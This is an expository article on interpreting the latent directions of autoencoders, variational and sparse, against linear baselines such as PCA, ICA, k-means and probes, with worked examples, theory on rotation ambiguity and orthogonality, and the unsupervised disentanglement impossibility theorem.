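# Linear baselines for interpreting the latent representations of autoencoders

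## Autoencoders, latent directions and linear baselines

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate representation, called the code. Engineers use autoencoders to compress images and generate new ones, and interpretability researchers use them to decompose the internal activations of language models. In all of these uses, people examine and name single units of the code or directions in it. For example, one unit seems to track the size of an object, and another seems to respond to legal terms. Older, simpler methods also yield directions that people can name. How much an autoencoder adds to these methods depends on what each one computes.

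### Encoder, decoder and code

The encoder is a function that turns an input $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, into a code $z$, a list of $M$ numbers. The decoder turns $z$ back into a list of $D$ numbers, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both functions together to shrink the reconstruction loss, which in the plainest version is the squared distance between input and reconstruction, averaged over the data:

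$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. This loss uses no labels, so training does not require a latent to match a concept that a person would recognise. Researchers have to work out what a latent means, if anything, after training.

If $M$ is much smaller than $D$, the network cannot simply copy its input and has to economise. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare such a code to principal component analysis (PCA), since both try to account for as much of the variation in the data as $M$ numbers allow; when encoder and decoder are both linear, PCA in fact minimises the loss. The usual yardstick is explained variance, the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction captures:

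$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the data. A model that outputs the mean for every input scores 0, and one that reproduces every input exactly scores 1.

Compression is possible because real data fill very little of the space that contains them. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016) uses 737,280 binary images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but five factors determine it completely: which of three shapes it shows, and that shape's horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation. Pixels drawn at random would almost never produce such an image. The data manifold is the curved, lower-dimensional region where the real data lie. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional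 Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) describes an encoder as embedding this region in the space of codes. A point outside the region is called off-manifold, as is a code that no real input produces.

### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder returns a small Gaussian cloud for each input instead of a single point: a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent $j$. Training draws a code from the cloud by computing $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$, with $\epsilon_j$ standard normal noise, and decodes that. The loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction term:

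$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss in probabilistic form; for a Gaussian decoder with fixed noise it reduces to squared error, up to a scale and a constant. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the cloud $q(z|x)$ departs from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution. For Gaussian clouds it has a simple formula:

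$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12 \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A latent with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every input incurs no penalty and carries no information about the input. A latent that places one input at $\mu_j = 2$ with $\sigma_j = 0.1$ incurs a penalty of about 3.8 nats (units of information, each roughly 1.44 bits) for that input. The network therefore uses a latent only where the gain in reconstruction exceeds the penalty.

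The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes divergence from the prior relative to reconstruction error. At $\beta = 1$ the loss is that of the original VAE. Higgins and colleagues raised $\beta$, hoping for disentanglement, the property that each latent responds to only one underlying factor of the data. Their VAE with ten latents and $\beta = 4$ came close to this. Two latents encoded position, one encoded size, two encoded rotation, and the other five stayed at the prior. Raising $\beta$ also blurs the reconstructions, because the latents carry less information about the input.

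People usually inspect a VAE by latent traversal, which means moving a code step by step along one latent or direction and decoding each step. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) give a typical procedure in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. They encode one image, vary a single latent from −3 to 3 while holding the others at their inferred values, and look at the row of decoded pictures. They tried it on images of a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With $\beta = 150$ the model used two latents, and small steps moved the dot smoothly. With $\beta = 1$ it spread the two factors over four latents, and at some points a small step made the dot jump or appear twice. We can tell that four latents were too many because this is a toy dataset with two known factors.

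### Sparse autoencoders

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the code is wider than the input, and the economy comes from a limit on how many latents are active at once. The input is typically an activation vector, the list of numbers that one layer of a language model computes for one token (a word or piece of a word). The language model itself stays frozen. A common form is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

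$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second term of the loss makes every active latent cost something, so training drives most of them to zero on any given input. An alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latents.

The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is column $j$ of the decoder matrix. When people report that an SAE has found a direction for some concept, they mean one of these columns. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fixed every direction to the same length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match. They chose such a wide dictionary because of superposition, the hypothesis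 that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, or 32 latents for each dimension of the activation vector. They set L0, the average number of latents active on one input, between 80 and 320, so on average fewer than one latent in 200 was active.

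An SAE of this form is closer to a linear method than the term "neural network" suggests. Each latent is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, with negative values set to zero, and the decoder is linear. The SAE differs from PCA in the number of directions it has, in that these directions can sit at any angle to one another, and in that setting negative values to zero lets it use a different small set of directions for each input.

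### The baselines

PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, gives the recipe: subtract the mean from each measurement, compute the covariance matrix, and take its eigenvectors. Suppose two measurements each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1:

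$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = 1\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the first principal component is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Components explain variance in proportion to their eigenvalues (*Learning with Covariance Matrices*, 2026), so the first explains $3/(3+1)$, or 75%. The mean-centered point $(3,1)$ has coordinate $4/\sqrt{2}$, about 2.83, on the first component. Decoding that number gives $(2,2)$, which preserves the average of the two measurements but loses their difference.

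Shlens notes that no linear code of the same size has a lower squared error than PCA. He also warns that PCA treats large variance as a sign of importance, which is a strong and sometimes wrong assumption. If the interesting quantity in the example were the difference between the two measurements, keeping only the first component would discard it.

Independent component analysis (ICA) models data as a linear mixture of several sources, such as a voice and some music recorded by microphones in fixed proportions. The recordings are $x = As$, where both the sources $s$ and the mixing matrix $A$ are unknown. ICA estimates an unmixing matrix $W$ that makes the entries of $Wx$ as statistically independent as possible. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) shows that the resulting directions need not be at right angles and often differ from the directions of greatest variance.

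PCA provides the first step, whitening, which rotates the data onto the principal components and rescales each to variance 1. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated, but *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that this is weaker than independence, since whitened data stays white under any further rotation. ICA then chooses the rotation. This works only if at most one source has a normal distribution, because whitened normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation. *Independent vector analysis* (2025) lists this condition among the model's assumptions. Even when it holds, the order and signs of the recovered components are arbitrary.

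The k-means algorithm sorts data into $k$ clusters. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The assignment step is nonlinear, but the result is still a list of fixed vectors. One can read k-means as an extreme SAE with $k$ latents, exactly one of which is active on each input, always at the value 1. The cluster centres are then the decoder columns.

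Unlike PCA, ICA and k-means, the remaining two baselines, difference in means and linear probes, need labels. Difference in means subtracts the average activation over inputs that lack a concept from the average over inputs that have it. A linear probe is a linear classifier, often logistic regression, that learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ predicts the label. Peng and colleagues describe earlier probing work in which a linear map was enough to read a word's part of speech from a language model's representation of it.

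A probe and a difference in means can point in different directions on the same data. Suppose two classes are normally distributed, both with the covariance matrix $C$ above, and their means differ by $(1,0)$. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $C^{-1}(1,0)$, and so to $(2,-1)$. The second measurement carries no information about the class by itself, but subtracting some of it cancels noise that the two measurements share. A good direction for detecting a concept may therefore differ from the direction in which the data move when the concept appears.

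### What a curved code can buy

All of these methods use fixed vectors, and points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 show where straight directions fall short. The point at angle $\theta$ is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, each coordinate has variance ½, and their covariance is zero. Both eigenvalues are therefore ½, so a single principal component explains 50% of the variance whichever way it points, even though the angle alone describes every point exactly. Shlens uses the same case, a person riding a Ferris wheel, as his example of PCA failing. ICA does no better, because the circle looks identical after any rotation and so nothing distinguishes one set of axes from another.

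A nonlinear autoencoder with one latent could store the angle and explain nearly all the variance, but it would reconstruct some points badly near where the circle closes. Points at 1° and 359° are neighbours in the plane but lie at opposite ends of the code. Any continuous encoder has this problem, because it must give some pair of opposite points the same code. Moving a point halfway round the circle swaps it with its opposite, so the difference between their codes changes sign and must be zero somewhere along the way. The decoder then reconstructs both points identically and must miss at least one of them by a distance of 1 or more. Training can confine these large errors to a short arc but cannot remove them.

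A second latent can solve this problem. Leeb and colleagues remark that a model may embed a periodic variable in two latents to keep the representation continuous, and the two rotation latents that Higgins and colleagues found behaved roughly like the cosine and sine of the angle. For the plain circle, an autoencoder with two latents has no advantage over two principal components, which also explain 100% of the variance. Images of a rotating heart trace a far more crooked loop through 4,096 dimensions, so two principal components would not explain all of their variance.

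### What a baseline is for

We should credit a learned feature only with what PCA misses. If an autoencoder with one latent explains 75% of the variance of the two correlated measurements, it has only matched PCA. If it explains 90% on the circle, where one principal component explains 50%, it has improved on PCA by 40 percentage points. The same comparison applies when interpreting what a latent represents. A latent that tracks the brightness of an image is not a discovery if the first principal component tracks it equally well.

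The subtraction is useful only to the extent that the two sides are well matched. For ordinary autoencoders, the natural match is a code of equal length, but for SAEs the right match is less obvious. An SAE with 80 active latents and PCA with 80 components both use 80 numbers per input, but in the SAE, which 80 of the 73,728 latents are active also varies with the input, and that alone can carry around 900 bits.

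The fair baseline also depends on the task. Peng and colleagues distinguish acting on a concept that someone has already specified from discovering concepts that nobody had thought to specify. A probe or a difference in means is a natural baseline for the first task, but neither can be used for the second because both need labels for the concept. The distinction is sound, but an SAE used for discovery still needs a baseline, and it has to outperform PCA, ICA or k-means.

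### Three claims about one direction

The sentence "this direction represents smiling" can mean that the direction helps reconstruct the data, that the value along it correlates with smiling, or that moving along it makes the output smile. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Reconstruction quality is the easiest criterion to measure but provides the least information about individual directions. Rotating the first two principal components together by any angle within the plane they span leaves the reconstruction of every point unchanged, so explained variance cannot show which pair of axes, if either, has a meaning. Higgins and colleagues found that the sharpest reconstructions from their VAEs often came from entangled codes, so selecting models by reconstruction quality would have passed over the disentangled ones.

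To test for correlation, a researcher collects the inputs that most activate a latent and looks for what they share, or checks the latent against labels. To test for control, the researcher changes the latent and observes the output. In a VAE this is called a traversal. In a language model, the researcher adds a decoder direction to the activations or removes one, which is called steering when the aim is to change what the model writes. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists top-activating inputs and interventions along decoder directions as ways to interpret an SAE latent. The two methods can disagree. Leeb and colleagues warn that a latent may correlate with a factor yet have no causal effect on it when the decoder generates new samples, which scores computed from the encoder alone cannot detect.

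One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined passed a test of each kind. It was active mostly on apostrophes, and removing it from the model's activations lowered the predicted score of the "s" after the apostrophe in "let's" more than that of any other token. But "apostrophe" was too broad a name for the latent, because it was inactive on some apostrophes, and other latents covered contexts such as "I'll" and "don't".

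## What theory says about the directions autoencoders learn

An autoencoder can reach the lowest possible squared error even when its individual latents mean nothing. We can show this exactly for linear autoencoders because we can write down every solution. We have no such complete description of nonlinear autoencoders, but for variational autoencoders, an argument about noise explains why single latents often correspond to something recognisable.

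### Linear autoencoders find a subspace

Suppose the encoder and decoder are plain matrices, $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $M$ rows and $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $M$ columns, and the data have mean zero. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - W_{\text{dec}}W_{\text{enc}}\,x\|^2$$

and it depends on the two matrices only through their product. The Eckart–Young theorem, a result on matrix approximation from 1936, identifies the best product of this rank. It projects each input onto the subspace that the top $M$ principal components span. The theorem does not fix the two factors. For any invertible matrix $G$, the encoder $GW_{\text{enc}}$ and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}G^{-1}$ have the same product, since $G^{-1}G$ cancels in the middle.

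Let $a$ and $b$ be an input's coordinates on the first two principal components. One optimal autoencoder with two latents stores $a$ and $b$ themselves. Another stores $u = a+b$ and $v = a+2b$, and its decoder recovers $a$ as $2u - v$ and $b$ as $v - u$. Both reconstruct every input identically. If $a$ happened to track size and $b$ brightness, a researcher could name both latents in the first autoencoder but not those in the second, because each of them mixes size and brightness.

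Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, credit Bourlard and Kamp with describing the minima of this loss in 1988. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, extended the analysis to every point where the gradient vanishes. They found that the only local minimum is the global one and that all other stationary points are saddle points, where the loss decreases in some direction. They call the minimum unique, but only the projection is unique; Baldi elsewhere writes "up to equivalence". A linear autoencoder has therefore not finished training if it reconstructs worse than PCA, and its latents may still be arbitrary once it reconstructs equally well.

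### What breaks the tie

Kunin and colleagues began with a puzzle. A 2018 paper by Plaut had reported recovering the principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder, which the freedom to insert $G$ should rule out. The training code turned out to include $L_2$ regularisation, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights:

$$\lambda\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\right)$$

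This penalty discourages stretching the code. Suppose a latent has encoder and decoder weight vectors of length 1, so it contributes $2\lambda$ to the penalty. Multiplying its encoder weights by 10 and dividing its decoder weights by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but raises the contribution to $100.01\lambda$. Rotating the whole code doesn't change the penalty, because a rotation preserves the total squared length of the weights. Kunin and colleagues proved that rotations and reflections are the only remaining freedom.

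A researcher can then recover the principal directions with a singular value decomposition of the decoder, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Each latent is still an arbitrary mixture of these directions. The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction. It multiplies the component along a principal direction with variance $v$ by $1 - \lambda/v$, and removes the component if the variance is below $\lambda$.

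Training fixes the rotation as well only if it treats the latents unequally. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, gave each latent its own penalty weight, $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2 < \dots < \lambda_M$. The loss is then lowest when the lightly penalised latents carry the directions of large variance. If the largest weight is smaller than the smallest variance to be kept, every minimum has the principal components in order, one per latent, up to sign. Nested dropout has the same effect. During training, it picks a random position in the code and switches off every latent after it, so the first latent has to be the most useful.

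Gradient descent quickly finds the right subspace but converges slowly to the right rotation, which is why the title says "eventually". Bao and colleagues measured the problem by the condition number, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature at the minimum, and derived a lower bound for it under the best possible choice of penalty weights. The bound is about 580 for ten components with variances 10, 9, and so on down to 1, and about 6,200 for twenty components with variances 20 down to 1. The slow phase hardly affects the training loss, so somebody who watched only the loss would stop early and have a good subspace with badly aligned latents.

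### Probabilistic PCA and the linear VAE

Probabilistic PCA, which Tipping and Bishop introduced in 1999, turns PCA into a model of how the data arise:

$$x = Wz + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is a standard normal code and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $s^2$ in every coordinate. The model's covariance is $WW^\top + s^2 I$. For the two correlated measurements of the previous section, one latent with $W = (1,1)$ and $s^2 = 1$ reproduces the covariance matrix exactly:

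$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The fitted column lies along the first principal component and has length $\sqrt{3-1}$, the square root of the eigenvalue minus the noise variance. The model drops directions with less variance than the noise, much as the $L_2$ penalty does. Kunin and colleagues proved a formal correspondence between the two, in which $\lambda$ takes the role of $s^2$.

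With two or more latents, their directions are again ambiguous, because the distribution of $z$ is the same after any rotation $R$, and $WR$ gives the same covariance as $W$. A linear VAE removes this ambiguity if the encoder's distribution over $z$ for each input has a diagonal covariance matrix. Bao and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Lucas and others that such a VAE can learn the probabilistic PCA solution with its latents aligned to the principal axes.

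The diagonal matrix matters because, under probabilistic PCA, the codes that could have produced a given $x$ form a Gaussian cloud with covariance

$$s^2\left(W^\top W + s^2 I\right)^{-1}$$

A VAE encoder with one standard deviation per latent can produce only Gaussians whose axes are parallel to the latent axes. Such a Gaussian can match the exact posterior only if $W^\top W$ is diagonal, meaning the columns of $W$ are orthogonal. At any other rotation, the mismatch adds to the VAE's loss.

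### Why noise favours orthogonal directions

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, extended this reasoning to nonlinear decoders. They first proved that the idealised VAE objective has no preferred rotation. With a standard normal prior and no restriction on the encoder's distributions, rotating every code and undoing the rotation in the decoder leaves the objective unchanged. The "accident" in the title is the restriction of the encoder to diagonal covariance, which they presume VAE designers adopted for ease of computation.

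They assume what they call the polarised regime, in which every latent is either active, with $\sigma_j^2$ far below 1, or passive, sitting at the prior while the decoder ignores it. The VAE of Higgins and colleagues, with five latents in use and five at the prior, fits the description. For an active latent $\sigma_j^2$ is negligible next to $-\log\sigma_j^2$, so the prior penalty on an input simplifies to

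$$\tfrac12\sum_{j}\left(\mu_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

with the sum running over the $m$ active latents. The penalty falls as the noise grows.

Noise also damages the reconstruction. Near the mean code $\mu$ the decoder is roughly linear, so noise $\epsilon$ in the code shifts the output by $J\epsilon$. The matrix $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, and its column $c_j$ records how the output changes per unit of latent $j$. The expected squared shift is

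$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\epsilon\|^2 = \sum_{j}\sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2$$

There are no cross terms between latents because the diagonal covariance makes their noises independent.

Now hold the penalty fixed. A rotation of the code does not change $\sum_j \mu_j^2$, so fixing the penalty fixes $\sum_j \log\sigma_j^2$, and with it the product of the $\sigma_j^2$. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives

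$$\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2\|c_j\|^2 \;\ge\; m\Big(\prod_{j}\sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/m}\Big(\prod_{j}\|c_j\|^2\Big)^{1/m}$$

with equality when every latent contributes the same amount of damage. A latent with a large effect on the output therefore gets little noise, which is why researchers can rank a VAE's latents by their average noise, much as PCA ranks components by variance.

Once the noise is optimal, only the product of the column lengths can still change. Rotating the code changes the columns but preserves the volume of the box they span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is at least this volume, with equality exactly when the columns are orthogonal. A rotation therefore minimizes the product when it makes the columns orthogonal.

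A decoder with columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ has determinant 1, so the columns span an area of 1. The product of their lengths is $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. Rotating the code axes by about 58° turns the columns into $(1.38, 0.85)$ and $(-0.33, 0.53)$. These are perpendicular, with lengths 1.62 and 0.62, whose product is 1.

The rotation reduces the damage only when the two latents have different amounts of noise. Suppose the penalty fixes $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$ at 0.0001. If each latent has a noise variance of 0.01, the damage is 0.03 both before and after the rotation. If the noise is split to minimize the damage in each case, the damage is 0.028 before the rotation and 0.020 after it. The best split after the rotation gives the long column a noise variance of about 0.004 and the short one about 0.026.

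If the encoder could use a full covariance matrix, it could tilt its noise cloud to suit any decoder. The lowest possible damage would then depend only on the volume, so no rotation would be better than another. The theory therefore predicts that an autoencoder with a full covariance matrix will not favor any rotation, which can be tested.

Rolínek and colleagues proved that, in this restricted problem, every local minimum is global and gives the decoder's Jacobian orthogonal columns at every data point. The proof depends on two substantial restrictions, holding the error of the noise-free reconstruction fixed and choosing a rotation separately for each data point. A real decoder is a single function, so its Jacobians at neighbouring points have to be consistent with each other, and it may not be possible for all of them to have orthogonal columns. The theorem gives a reason for training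 to favour orthogonal columns, but only experiments can show how close trained decoders come to having them.

### From orthogonal columns to principal components

Orthogonal columns are not necessarily principal components. If the latents are the two correlated measurements, each divided by $\sqrt2$ to give it variance 1, the decoder's columns are $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, \sqrt2)$. These columns are perpendicular, but neither lies along a principal component.

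Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) acknowledged this gap in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* and closed it for linear VAEs. They proved that a linear VAE in the polarised regime ends up with the same alignment as PCA. The prior penalty brings the mean of each active latent to roughly unit variance, so the length of a column equals the standard deviation of the data along it. In the example, the product of lengths is 2, but it falls to 1.73 if the code stores the two principal coordinates instead, with lengths $\sqrt3$ and 1. By Hadamard's inequality again, the product of the variances along any perpendicular axes is at least the determinant of the covariance matrix, and the principal axes attain this minimum.

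For nonlinear VAEs they offer only an intuition. The noise covers a small neighbourhood of each code, so the latents should align with the variance in that neighbourhood. They illustrate this with a point cloud made of many small clusters, whose axes are at an angle to those of the whole cloud. A linear VAE aligned its latents with the axes of the whole cloud, as PCA does, while a nonlinear VAE aligned them with the axes of the clusters.

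Neither PCA nor the VAE can single out individual directions when the variances along them are equal. Rolínek and colleagues spread points evenly over a square, embedded it linearly in three dimensions, and trained linear β-VAEs (VAEs with a penalty weight $\beta$ other than 1) to recover its two sides. They scored disentanglement from 0 to 1 by how much better the best latent predicts a side than the second-best latent does. When the sides were equally long, repeated runs gave arbitrarily rotated codes and an average score of 0.51. Stretching one side by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and by a factor of 1.5 to 0.98. The two sides were statistically independent in all three cases, and uniform variables are not normal, so ICA could in principle have identified the sides even in the square, whereas the β-VAE needed a difference in variance.

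### Testing the noise argument

Rolínek and colleagues tested the prediction on five datasets, including dSprites (the shape images from the previous section) and MNIST (handwritten digits). At each data point, they took the singular value decomposition of the decoder's Jacobian and measured how far its code-side rotation was from merely reordering or flipping the latents. This distance to orthogonality is 0 when the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal. They used a randomly initialised decoder for the reference value.

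| Data | VAE or β-VAE | Plain autoencoder | Full-covariance VAE | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, linear embedding | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Square, nonlinear embedding | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| dSprites | 0.76 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| MNIST | 1.59 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.36 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.11 |

The most informative control is the full-covariance VAE, which keeps the noise and the prior penalty and drops only the restriction to a diagonal covariance, on which the noise theory depends. On every dataset, its decoder was about as far from orthogonal as a plain autoencoder's, or slightly further. This is strong evidence that the diagonal covariance causes the alignment, and that neither noise nor compression is enough by itself.

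The effect is much weaker on images than on the squares. On MNIST the VAE covered only a quarter of the distance from the random decoder to perfect orthogonality, and on dSprites the β-VAE covered about three fifths. The assumption of a polarised regime does not seem to explain this, because the simplified penalty stayed within 3% of the exact one for at least 90% of training in every setting tested. The curvature of the decoder and imperfect training are more likely causes, though the experiments do not separate them.

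Models with more nearly orthogonal decoders had higher disentanglement scores. On dSprites, the β-VAE scored 0.33 and the ordinary VAE 0.21, compared with 0.12 for a VAE with a full covariance matrix and 0.09 for the plain autoencoder. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those with more nearly orthogonal decoders also tended to score higher. But 0.33 is a low score for images with five known factors. Orthogonality helps only if the factors themselves change the images in perpendicular directions with different variances.

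### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no objective can find the true factors of arbitrary data without labels or further assumptions, whatever the factors' variances. Their theorem states that, for any two or more independent factors $z$ with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$ almost everywhere.

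The proof constructs $f$ in four steps. The function first replaces each factor with its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables. It then converts each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable. Next, it rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, which leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Finally, it reverses the first two steps.

Suppose the factors are the position and size of a shape, both uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45°. The pair $(0.5, 0.5)$ becomes $(0,0)$ in normal values, which the rotation doesn't change, so $f$ returns $(0.5, 0.5)$. If only the size increases, to 0.84, the normal values become about $(0, 1)$. The rotation then gives $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and $f$ returns about $(0.24, 0.76)$, so changing one original factor has changed both new ones.

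One program could draw position and size at random and render an image. Another could draw the two mixed quantities from the same uniform distribution, convert them to position and size with the inverse of $f$, and render the image. The two programs' outputs have identical distributions, so no method that uses only the images can determine which program produced them. A code that is disentangled with respect to position and size is thoroughly entangled with respect to the mixed quantities. Locatello and colleagues note that research on nonlinear ICA had reached similar results in 1999.

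The theorem does not rule out linear ICA, because ICA also assumes that the factors are mixed linearly. For uniform factors, the function $f$ is nonlinear, so this assumption excludes it. For normal factors, $f$ is a rotation, which linear mixing allows, and ICA fails.

The theorem covers only priors with independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend further. It does not rule out success on particular data, since real images may have structure that a method can exploit. Such success requires an inductive bias (a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others) and data that suit it. After training over 14,000 models and finding that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, Locatello and colleagues urged researchers to make these biases explicit.

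The noise argument explains where VAEs get this bias. Zietlow and colleagues propose that VAEs disentangle the standard test datasets because the factors in those datasets happen to line up with the directions of greatest local variance. They report that small changes to the images, which left the factors intact, sharply lowered most of the VAEs' scores. If they are right, the successes of VAEs are consistent with the theorem, but a good score on one dataset does not reliably predict a good score on another.

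### Sparse autoencoders between k-means and PCA

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no noise and no prior, so the argument about orthogonal columns does not apply to them. Their directions depend on which latents are active together. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that an SAE is a linear map plus a constant once the set of active latents is fixed. The full SAE is made up of many such maps, each valid in its own region of activation space. A TopK SAE with $M$ latents has up to $\binom{M}{K}$ regions.

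PCA is the dense extreme of sparse autoencoding. If $K = M$, TopK removes nothing, so the SAE is an ordinary linear autoencoder, whose best solution is the principal subspace. A ReLU SAE can also reproduce PCA by using two latents for each component, one for positive values and one for negative.

At $K = 1$ the SAE approaches k-means. Let the encoder weights of latent $i$ be a cluster centre $m_i$ and its constant $-\tfrac12\|m_i\|^2$. The latent's score on an input is then

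$$m_i\cdot x - \tfrac12\|m_i\|^2 = \tfrac12\|x\|^2 - \tfrac12\|x-m_i\|^2$$

The term $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ is the same for every latent, so the nearest centre has the largest score and the SAE sorts inputs into the same clusters as k-means. However, the active latent's value varies within a cluster, whereas in k-means it stays at 1. Adding a large number $B$ to every score leaves the sorting unchanged, and if the decoder columns are $m_i/B$, the reconstruction approaches $m_i$ as $B$ grows. K-means is therefore a limiting case of the TopK SAE when the length of the decoder columns is unconstrained.

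Budd and colleagues derived the best autoencoder that can use a different linear map in each region. It clusters the data somewhat as k-means does, then runs a separate PCA within each cluster. An SAE is somewhat less accurate. In a small test with 100 points in three clusters on a plane, SAEs had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with one local principal component added.

A drawback of local PCA for interpretation is that its first latent means unrelated things in different clusters. An SAE uses one dictionary for all inputs, so latent 512 refers to the same direction wherever it is active. Lower reconstruction error for local PCA would therefore not show which code is easier to interpret.

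### Why a sparse dictionary need not be unique

Sparsity usually rules out rotating the code, because rotation tends to make more latents active. More than one dictionary can still fit, however. If the penalty is on the sum of latent values, one latent at value 2 and two identical latents at value 1 have the same penalty and reconstruct the input equally well.

A more serious ambiguity is which concepts have a latent at all. Suppose activations encode a colour (red or blue) and a shape (square or circle) with four perpendicular directions of length 1, and each input is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction. A dictionary with latents for red, blue, square and circle reconstructs every input perfectly with two active latents at value 1, so the activations sum to 2. A dictionary with latents for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle also has four directions of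 length 1 and zero error, but each input activates only one latent, at value $\sqrt2$. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the compound dictionary, which has no latent for red. For a TopK SAE with $K = 2$, the two dictionaries are equally good because both have zero error.

What an SAE learns also depends on its dictionary size, which the researcher chooses. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents if each colour and each shape has its own, and 100 if each combination does. An SAE with 20 latents has too few to cover every combination, but one with 100 can lower its loss by learning them. Finding no latent for "red" in a wide SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a direction for red.

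Mathematicians have proved that sparse dictionaries are unique under certain conditions. Roughly, the data must be sparse combinations of a fixed set of sufficiently independent directions, and the sample must contain each combination in enough different proportions. The toy data fail the second condition because they contain only four distinct inputs, each with colour and shape at equal strength. If the two strengths varied independently, a red-square latent alone could not reconstruct every red square. Nobody knows whether the activations of a language model meet such conditions. Experiments with planted features can test whether an autoencoder recovers known directions, but they cannot establish that real activations have the same structure.

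### What agreement with PCA is worth

If a VAE latent and the first principal component both track the size of an object, theory suggests that they agree because both methods favour directions of large variance. They would therefore be likely to agree whether or not size is a natural unit of description. Agreement between the VAE and ICA would be stronger evidence that it is, because ICA selects directions by independence, although its preliminary whitening step uses PCA.

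Disagreement between a VAE's latents and the principal components is harder to interpret than agreement. A latent may follow a curve that no straight direction can follow, or the training run may have settled on a poor rotation. PCA on a small neighbourhood of an image would help distinguish these cases because, under the noise argument, the latents should match the local components rather than the global ones.

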